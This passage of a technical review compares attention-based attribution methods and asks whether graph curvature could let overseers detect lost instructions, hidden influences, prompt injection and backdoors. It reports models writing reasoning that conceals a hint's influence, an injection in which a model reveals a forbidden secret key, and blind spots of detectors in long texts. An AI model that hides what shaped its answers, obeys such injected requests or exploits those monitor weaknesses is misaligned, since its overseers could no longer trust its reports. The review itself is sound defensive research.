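| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw attention was informative in the first layer, where each position still holds a single word, and nearly useless in the next two. This counts against computing curvature on a deep layer alone and interpreting the result in terms of the input words. The advantage of following whole routes did not carry over to a larger, pre-trained model that classified film reviews, where all three methods had correlations with gradients below 0.15.

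In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) changed the edge capacities. Their best version multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the output would change with that weight, and discards negative products. They also added a small penalty for edges close to empty or full, which leaves exactly one solution. Without it, the size of the largest flow is unique, but there can be many ways to divide it among the tokens, so two calculations may credit different words.

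On IMDb, masking the highest-scoring words lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.50 with the new scores, compared with 0.31 for plain attention flow and 0.33 for raw attention. That improvement came from the gradients, not the flow calculation. The tests covered only text classifiers without a causal mask.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also prove that the new scores are Shapley values, a standard way to divide credit fairly. This guarantee is weaker than it seems because they define the worth of a group of words as the sum of the words' individual flows, so each word's share is automatically its own flow. The proof does not show that removing a word would change the output by an amount equal to its flow.

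*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) replaced the attention weights. Its edges stand for the vectors that a model adds together: the weighted value vectors from each head, the residual connection and the MLP output. An edge is important if its vector is close to the resulting sum, so a vector pointing the opposite way has zero importance. The algorithm starts at the final representation, keeps every incoming edge above a threshold, and then does the same for the nodes those edges come from. It traced 50 examples in about 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an algorithm based on interventions, and recovered most of the same attention heads.

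### RIFT, the path of least resistance

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, use the same attention-and-residual graph as rollout but score a token by its single best route. An edge's conductance is half the attention averaged over heads, plus one half if the edge joins a token to its own previous representation. The edge's resistance is the inverse of its conductance. For a source token *s*,

$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \left(\min_{P}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{c_\ell(j_\ell, j_{\ell-1})}\right)^{-1},$$

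where the route *P* passes through positions $j_0 = s, j_1, \dots, j_L$ and ends at the last token of the prompt. The algorithm works backwards from the last layer. For each token it tries every position the route could move to next, adds that edge's resistance to the cheapest remaining route from there, and keeps the lowest total. One pass scores every token.

If every layer has the attention matrix of "The cat sat down", the scores for influence on "down" are:

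| Token | Best route over 2 layers | Resistance | RIFT, 2 layers | Rollout, 2 layers | RIFT, 8 layers | Rollout, 8 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | The, The, down | 6.0 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.083 | 0.86 |
| cat | cat, sat, down | 10.7 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.09 |
| sat | two routes tie | 8.3 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.055 | 0.03 |
| down | down, down, down | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.075 | 0.02 |

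After eight layers, rollout ranks the tokens exactly from first to last, because earlier tokens have more routes to the answer. A 28-layer model has 28 routes to the answer from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from the token 100 places before it. Jin and colleagues prove that if all edges are equally strong, attention flow grows in proportion to a token's distance from the answer, rollout grows far faster, and RIFT is the same for every token.

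They tested the scores on four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In each prompt they chose 12 tokens, replaced each one with a random token of the same kind, and measured the change in the model's preference for its answer. They did this twice per token and averaged the two changes. Most prompts were synthetic tasks, such as looking up a letter in a list of records, and the rest were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They fixed the comparisons before measuring any effects on the 576 test prompts. The table gives average rank correlations with the measured effects:

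| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Distance from the answer | Rollout | Attention flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First of two conflicting values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

(The distance score is higher for tokens closer to the answer.)

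RIFT performed better in all 27 planned comparisons. The effects of two random replacements of the same token agreed at 0.59 to 0.71, and RIFT predicted the effect of one replacement 77% to 96% as well as the other replacement did. RIFT scored a whole prompt in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on a CPU, while the replacements took several seconds on a GPU.

Much of this success comes from separating relevant records from filler. On the synthetic tasks, a score that only marks the relevant tokens would reach a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, better than RIFT's. Among the other tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, though the measured effects there were also noisy. The method may also be more elaborate than necessary. Scoring a route by its weakest edge alone did equally well in four of nine datasets, and the strongest single attention weight from the answer position came close in some.

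Including the lengths of the value vectors did not improve predictions on the synthetic tasks and made them slightly worse on the Wikipedia questions. So attention weights can predict influence well despite what they leave out. However, the 12 tokens were mostly ordinary words, and Kobayashi's results suggest that attention weights are most misleading for separators and punctuation. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how RIFT would rank an attention sink. They also covered only prompts of up to about 300 tokens and single-token answers.

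Jin and colleagues cite curvature as background but do not compare RIFT with it. They did test effective resistance, which has been a better guide than curvature in some work on graph networks, but the results were discouraging. Its correlation with the measured effects was between −0.14 and 0.14, because it too mostly reflected position.

Directed Forman curvature would probably also rank tokens by position, as attention flow does. In at least 94% of prompts, RIFT's best route from the token that holds the answer was a single jump to the last position, so the natural comparison is the curvature of that edge. If all edges have the same length, that curvature is 3 − *s* for a source at position *s*, which ranks the tokens from first to last. A fair test would have to correct for position.

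### Interventions

An intervention changes something inside the model or its input and measures the effect on the output. One can block an attention edge by setting its raw score to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens. The remaining weights then increase so that the row still sums to 1. If "down" can no longer attend to "The", its attention to "sat" rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The output may change because information from "The" is missing or because "sat" now has more weight. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged but makes the head's output smaller than usual, which can also disturb later layers.

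*AtMan (2023)* changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. Its mean average precision at finding the passage that answers a question was 73.7, compared with 23.1 for rollout in the same kind of model.

In activation patching, a narrower test, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. A standard example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The contrasting prompt uses three different names instead of repeating one. If copying one head's output changes the model's preference for "Mary", that head helps cause the difference in output between the two prompts.

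The result depends on which prompts are used as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita examined prompts in which a model must complete a year with a number larger than an earlier one. The usual contrast is a prompt whose earlier year ends in 01, but the heads for this task were about as active on those prompts as on the originals. They were less active when the earlier year ended in 00. The 01 prompts still require the model to compare numbers, since 00 would be wrong, so they are poor examples of prompts without the task.

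A null result is also ambiguous, because if two heads carry the same fact, blocking either one may change nothing. For the same reason, blocking a low-curvature edge is informative only when compared with blocking edges of similar weight and position. Farzam et al. removed attention edges according to their curvature and got opposite results in their two models.

### Attribution graphs as an alternative

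In an attribution graph, an edge's weight is an estimate of how much one component contributed to another. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models (2026)* gives a common formula,

$$A_{i \to j} = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial f_i}\, f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of an internal feature. If a feature has an activation of 3 and each unit of it raises a later feature by 0.5, the edge's weight is 1.5.

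The usual way to build such a graph is to replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP using a few active and often interpretable features. The attention weights are then held fixed so that the contributions are additive. The graph includes the value vectors, the residual connection and an approximation of the MLPs. It can't show why the model attended where it did, and it describes the substitute model, which may differ from the original.

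Two studies have used the shape of these graphs to detect errors. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built one graph for each reasoning step of Llama 3.1 8B and trained a classifier on the graphs' properties. Its AUC for detecting wrong steps was 92.5 on synthetic arithmetic and 70.2 on GSM8K, while the best baselines scored 76.5 and 62.6. But removing all the topological features, such as density and centrality, lowered the arithmetic AUC only to 90.9, and statistics about individual nodes mattered more. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0 on GSM8K, so the signs of an error differed between tasks.

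Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied questions that a model must answer from retrieved documents. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths, more connections and less concentration on a single hub than those for incorrect answers. A detector based on the graphs was on average 11.5% more accurate than the weak baseline of asking the model whether its own answer was right. The study's six graph measures do not include curvature.

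No one appears to have published a study of curvature on attribution graphs. These graphs suit curvature better than attention weights do, because pruning removes edges, so alternative routes can really be absent, and because the edges connect layers in the order in which information moves. But contributions can be negative, and the usual curvature formulas need positive weights. Taking absolute values would treat two contributions that cancel as two open routes. Pruning itself could also create bottlenecks. The amount of computation is another obstacle, since Zhao and colleagues describe their own method as too computationally intensive for practical use as a verifier.

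### Which claims need an intervention?

A claim that curvature helps detect errors can be supported by testing its predictions on new data and comparing them with predictions from simpler signals, such as length and self-attention. Attention doesn't have to be a faithful record of what the model did. Kim and colleagues make only this kind of predictive claim. A claim about the graph itself needs even less evidence. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* states that its "information flow" refers to the rollout calculation, not the model's actual hidden states, so the calculation is enough to support its claims about that flow.

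Jalilifard and colleagues go further and describe Forman curvature as a measure of the information flow through an edge. To support that, they would have to compare edges with similar attention, change the earlier token, and show that the later token responds less where they infer a bottleneck. They would also have to measure lost context to support their claim that it occurs together with bottlenecks, since a model may answer wrongly only because it never learned the fact.

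The claim that a bottleneck caused an error requires the most evidence, because one has to relieve the bottleneck and see the error disappear. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with a single feature. Their model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. They traced the error to a feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They report only one other correction, made by strengthening a feature, so their results show that the method can work but not how often it does.

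Guo and colleagues tested a correction on a larger scale. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and attention to the retrieved documents by 0.5. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. They compared the altered model only with the unaltered one, on the same questions they had used for the diagnosis. The result shows that redirecting attention can correct answers. To show that they had found the cause, they would need to find that equally large changes elsewhere in the attention help less.

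## Could curvature warn overseers of routing failures or hidden information flow?

Overseers of a deployed language model might use curvature to notice routing failures, in which relevant context, such as an instruction or a fact, does not reach the answer. They might also use it to notice hidden information flow, in which some content shapes the answer without appearing in the model's written reasoning.

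No published study appears to have used attention-graph curvature to detect routing failures, hidden information flow, backdoors, deception or prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads). *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) has the closest title, but its curvature describes shifts of meaning in a space of word embeddings. The relevant evidence comes from detectors that use attention or other internal signals without curvature.

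### A lost instruction

Suppose an assistant's prompt begins with an instruction not to give out customers' addresses, and 1,000 tokens later the model gives one out. An overseer could watch the edge from the last token before the answer back to the instruction. In the directed Forman curvature that Kim and colleagues use, this edge's curvature falls when its attention weakens, so a low value could be a warning.

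The drop would be hard to see if the instruction is near the start. For an edge from the last token, the formula subtracts one term for each token before the instruction token. Suppose the attention on the edge drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the instruction token spreads its own attention evenly over itself and everything before it. If it is the fifth token, the curvature falls by about 3, from −4.8 to −7.6. If it is the 901st, the curvature falls by about 307, from −738 to −1,045. Averaging these terms over the adjoining edges removes the imbalance, because the average rises by 41% in both cases.

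Summarising the edges by quantiles, as Kim and colleagues do, can also hide the change. A ten-token instruction accounts for about 1% of the last token's edges in a 1,000-token text, so the median and quartiles would hardly move. Overseers would do better to choose the important tokens in advance and track their edges. That is practical for a fixed instruction, but not for a fact somewhere in a retrieved document.

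Overseers would also have to look in the right layers. Jalilifard and colleagues calculated curvature only in the last five layers. In Jin and colleagues' RIFT experiments, the best route from the token that held the answer usually jumped to the last position before those layers. On synthetic tasks, the jump most often happened at layer 20 of 28 in the smaller Qwen3 models, 25 of 36 in a larger one and 16 of 28 in Llama 3.2. Guo and colleagues found that correct answers to questions about retrieved documents relied more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, and wrong answers more on the early ones. The attribution graphs for wrong answers also had lower average degree and density, so curvature would have to provide information that these simpler measures don't.

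Curvature could also miss an instruction that the model receives but does not follow. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) gives an example in which the user tells the model a secret key, forbids it to reveal the key and asks for a translation. The text to be translated contains a request for the key, and the model replies with the key, so that information evidently reached the answer. The prohibition next to it may have reached the answer too but been overridden by the attacker's request, in which case there need not be a weak edge for curvature to detect.

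### An unmentioned influence

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes a case of possible hidden information flow. Llama 3.1 8B answered a mathematics question with E. When the prompt included a hint pointing to B, the correct answer, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint.

If the derivation attends strongly to the hint, the edge between them might have unusually high curvature under Kim and colleagues' formula and unusually low curvature under Jalilifard and colleagues' formula.

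However, a hint need not act through one strong edge. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model questions with hints that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the suggested answer. For each question, they took a piece of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, pasted each shortened version into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish it 100 times.

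The model gave the suggested answer more often as more of the reasoning was pasted in. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning with a hint.

This is a serious difficulty for any measure of the attention graph, because once the hint has affected the wording, the wording itself influences the text that follows. In the pasted versions, the graph has no node for the hint, yet the bias remains. A monitor would have to detect the influence while the model is writing the biased sentences, when each sentence has only a small effect.

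The source can also be a tiny part of the text. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3 8B assess identical résumés under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. The name and email address made up about 10 of the roughly 1,230 tokens. Models almost never mention this kind of bias in their reasoning.

Even with a perfect measure of influence, someone would still have to check whether the written reasoning mentions the source. Models vary widely in how often they mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Earlier evaluations found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

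These rates depend on how researchers count an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Overseers who can read the thinking text may therefore need an internal signal in far fewer cases.

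*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The experiments of Macar and colleagues are compatible with this, because the written steps did affect the answer. But a reader could not have known that the hint influenced those steps.

### Unfaithful reasoning or just a wrong answer?

A curvature detector for unfaithful reasoning might really be detecting wrong answers, since the existing studies link curvature to hallucinations and mistaken steps. Angdembay and colleagues found this problem in other detectors using FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of about 1,300 pieces of reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The answer was wrong in 69% of the unfaithful cases. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUC of 0.70, at least as good as any automatic metric they tested.

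When correct and wrong answers were analyzed separately, the better metrics reached 0.63 to 0.67 on correct answers, but no metric was detectably better than chance on wrong ones. A language model that read and judged the reasoning did better, with 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on wrong ones.

Internal signals helped in some cases. A linear probe on the representations of Llama 3.1 8B reached about 0.67 among wrong answers, where the metrics had failed. For Qwen2.5 7B, a probe worked among correct answers but not detectably among wrong ones. In both models, probes trained on one group did not transfer to the other. These results give little support for a universal internal sign of unfaithfulness, though some of the groups were small.

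*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents the method most similar to a curvature-based one. It builds two graphs whose nodes are the sentences of the reasoning. One graph describes each sentence by an attribution graph of the computation behind it, and the other by the model's representations of the sentence's words. The unfaithfulness score is a transport distance between the two graphs, which measures how poorly their nodes and connections match. Ollivier–Ricci curvature also uses a transport distance, but it does not compare a computation with an explanation.

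On four FaithCoT-Bench datasets, the method outperformed the existing detectors it was compared with. But its graphs have no nodes for the prompt, so a high score would not show that a hint caused the mismatch.

### Which sentences does later reasoning depend on?

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested how well attention identifies the sentences that matter in long reasoning. They used 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each. To measure a sentence's importance, they had the model rewrite the solution from that point 100 times and compared the versions in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations.

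Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The sentences these heads attended to most tended to have more effect on later text, but the correlation was only 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later tokens changed. The correlation between these changes and the results of rewriting was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

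Low correlations are partly expected, because rewriting includes indirect effects and both measures are noisy. But they suggest that attention is a weaker guide over thousands of tokens than in the short prompts Jin and colleagues used.

### Detecting injected instructions

The best evidence that attention can reveal a change in routing comes from research on prompt injection. Attention Tracker, a 2025 method, measures how the last token of a prompt divides its attention between the user's instruction and the outside data. If a head gives 0.3 to the instruction and 0.1 to the data, its focus score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If an injected command reverses these amounts, the score drops to 0.25. The method averages the scores of heads that reacted strongly to attacks in a training set.

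Gupta and Tembey compared it with four other methods on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the model visibly did what the attacker wanted. The table gives the AUC for separating each group of attacks from the harmless prompts.

| Method and what it measures | Qwen3.6: successful | Qwen3.6: failed | Gemma 4: successful | Gemma 4: failed |
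| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention Tracker: attention to the instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe: signs that the model has met an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe: resemblance of outside text to system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens: concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield: presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

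Attention Tracker was best at detecting successful attacks, and PIShield at detecting failed ones. A model may recognise a blatant attack and refuse it, so an injection can be easy to detect and still do no harm. Gupta and Tembey point to similar results in *BASIS* (2026). Its detector identified injections perfectly, but among attacks the same score predicted success with an AUC of only 0.707. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953.

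This is encouraging for detecting routing failures, because attention appears to track whether the attacker's text takes over. It doesn't prove that the shift in attention causes the takeover. Successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording or length, and Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked.

The signal is much less reliable in long texts. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on five models. Its average AUC was 0.97 on short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, where the attacks are hidden in long outputs from an agent's tools. They had only 51 AgentDojo samples, so the 0.57 figure is imprecise.

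Length alone can produce this failure. If attention is spread evenly across tokens, 20 instruction tokens and 80 data tokens give a focus score of 0.20. With 1,980 data tokens, the score falls to 0.01 even without an attack. Curvature also depends on length, so it could fail in the same way.

Kawasaki and Lee also found that in Qwen2 1.5B, an attack lowered the focus on the instruction in nearly all heads on short prompts, but raised it in about 42% of heads on AgentDojo. A classifier that could weight heads positively or negatively reached an average AUC of 0.94 over the five models when trained on AgentDojo, but at most 0.65 when trained on other data. A detector may therefore need training examples from the setting where people use it.

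An instruction in outside data is not always an attack. *AlignSentinel* (2026) trains a classifier on attention maps to distinguish instructions that conflict with the higher-priority instruction from those that agree with it. The two kinds of instruction can have similar wording and attention patterns.

For backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears, the nearest attention signal is agreement between heads. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) examines the attention from generated tokens to the prompt. For three types of backdoor, the 99th percentile of similarity between heads was 0.89 to 0.93 on clean inputs and 0.97 to 0.995 on inputs with the trigger. Averaging the heads first would erase this signal, because two heads that each give a token 0.4 of their attention have the same average as one that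 gives it 0.8 and one that gives it none.

### Most alarms would be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are bad, and a detector catches half of them while also flagging 5% of the good ones. It raises 50 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about one alarm in eleven is correct, and it misses the other 50 bad answers.

Catching half the bad answers at that false-alarm rate requires an AUC of about 0.88, if the scores of good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, other AUCs would give these results:

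| AUC | Bad answers caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 32 | 495 | 6% |
| 0.88 | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 75 | 495 | 13% |

Jalilifard and colleagues' hallucination detector, which does not use curvature, averaged about 0.80. If it caught 50 bad answers, it could flag no more than 50 good ones, or 0.5% of them, for at least half of its alarms to be right.

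Such a detector could still be useful as a first filter. A reviewer who checks the 545 flagged answers would find 50 bad ones, compared with about 5 in a random sample of the same size. Suppose a slower second check then catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. About 70 flagged answers would remain, and 45 of them would be bad. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to long texts, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

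### What a monitor would need

Overseers can calculate curvature only if they can run the model's weights or the company that runs the model calculates it for them. They also need the attention weights, which fast attention routines discard. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, keeping the attention matrices raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB at 2,048 tokens, while a detector that used the model's representations needed 2.2 GB. In Kim and colleagues' curvature tests, the larger models ran out of memory at a length well below about 4,200 tokens, the average length of the solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied.

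Calculating curvature only for the edges that leave the last token would take less memory. Their curvature depends on the last row of the attention matrix and on one sum for each earlier token. Under the causal mask, that sum never changes once the model has processed the token, so the monitor could store the sum and discard the token's row. For 100,000 tokens and 32 layers, the stored sums would take up about 13 MB, compared with about 20 TB for all the matrices. This method would require a custom attention routine, which could slow the model down.

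Each model would also need its own baseline, since hallucinations were associated with opposite attention patterns in different model families. The results on AgentDojo suggest that overseers would need a separate baseline for each kind of task and range of lengths. They would also need new baselines after every model update.

### A test of routing failures

A convincing test would create routing failures on purpose, so that researchers know which information was lost. They could put an invented fact in a long prompt, such as "The code for the north gate is 4172", and ask for the code at the end. The model can't have learned an invented code in training, so researchers wouldn't confuse lost context with missing knowledge. The prompts should vary in length and in where the fact appears. Jin and colleagues used a task only if the model could answer at least 80% of trial prompts, and the same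 rule would be sensible here.

The researchers would then run each prompt in several versions:

| Change to the model | Expected effect on the fact | Should the detector raise an alarm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | It reaches the answer | No |
| Block all later attention to the fact | It is lost | Yes |
| Block attention to a filler sentence that received as much attention | It reaches the answer | No |
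| Block only the last token's attention to the fact | It may arrive through other tokens | Only if it is lost |
| Replace the fact's value vectors with those of a filler sentence | Its content is lost | Yes |

The filler sentence is an essential control because blocking attention removes edges from the graph, and a detector could succeed just by noticing that edges are missing. Replacing the value vectors, by contrast, leaves the attention weights in the first altered layer unchanged, so curvature can detect the information loss only if that loss changes attention in later layers.

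The expected effects are too unreliable to serve as labels. For each version, the researchers should replace the code with different numbers and check whether the answer changes to match. If it doesn't, the fact has been lost.

The next step is to train a classifier to detect failures from text length, the fact's position, and the attention graph's entropy, self-attention and degree (the total attention a token receives). Researchers should then add curvature and measure how many more failures the classifier catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. They should also compare curvature with RIFT, which needs the same attention matrices. On Jin and colleagues' synthetic prompts, RIFT separated tokens in the relevant records from other tokens with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99.

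To test whether the arrangement of the edges matters, the researchers could also shuffle each token's attention among the earlier tokens and recalculate curvature. Shuffling preserves the length, the entropy and each token's attention to itself exactly. If curvature from the shuffled graphs helps the classifier as much as curvature from the real ones, the classifier is not using information about routes.

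The final evaluation should use models and tasks that were not used to train the classifier. A classifier built for 32 layers can't be applied directly to a model with 48, so the inputs need a common form, such as curvature at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, relative to the same model's values on ordinary text. The evaluation also needs enough good answers to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. At a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 good answers would produce only about 5 false alarms, which is too few, while 10,000 would produce about 50.

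### A test of hidden information flow

To test the detector on hidden information flow, the researchers would plant a hint. They would ask each question many times with and without it, because a single changed answer may be due to chance. When Angdembay and colleagues repeated questions that Llama or Qwen had first got wrong, the model solved 59% of them on another attempt without any hint. The detector would have to distinguish hints that changed the answers from hints that had no effect, using only reasoning that doesn't mention the hint.

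Both groups should contain the same mix of correct and wrong answers and, as far as possible, similar questions. In Angdembay and colleagues' data, the cases with and without hints came from different questions, and a probe given only the question could partly distinguish them (AUC of about 0.65).

Success on planted cases may not carry over to natural ones. Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes on reasoning that models had written when told to justify a given answer. These probes worked well on similar examples but did not transfer to the reasoning that people had labelled as unfaithful. Probes trained on unmentioned hints did transfer in some cases. The last stage of either test should therefore use natural failures, such as wrong answers to questions when the retrieved documents contained the evidence.
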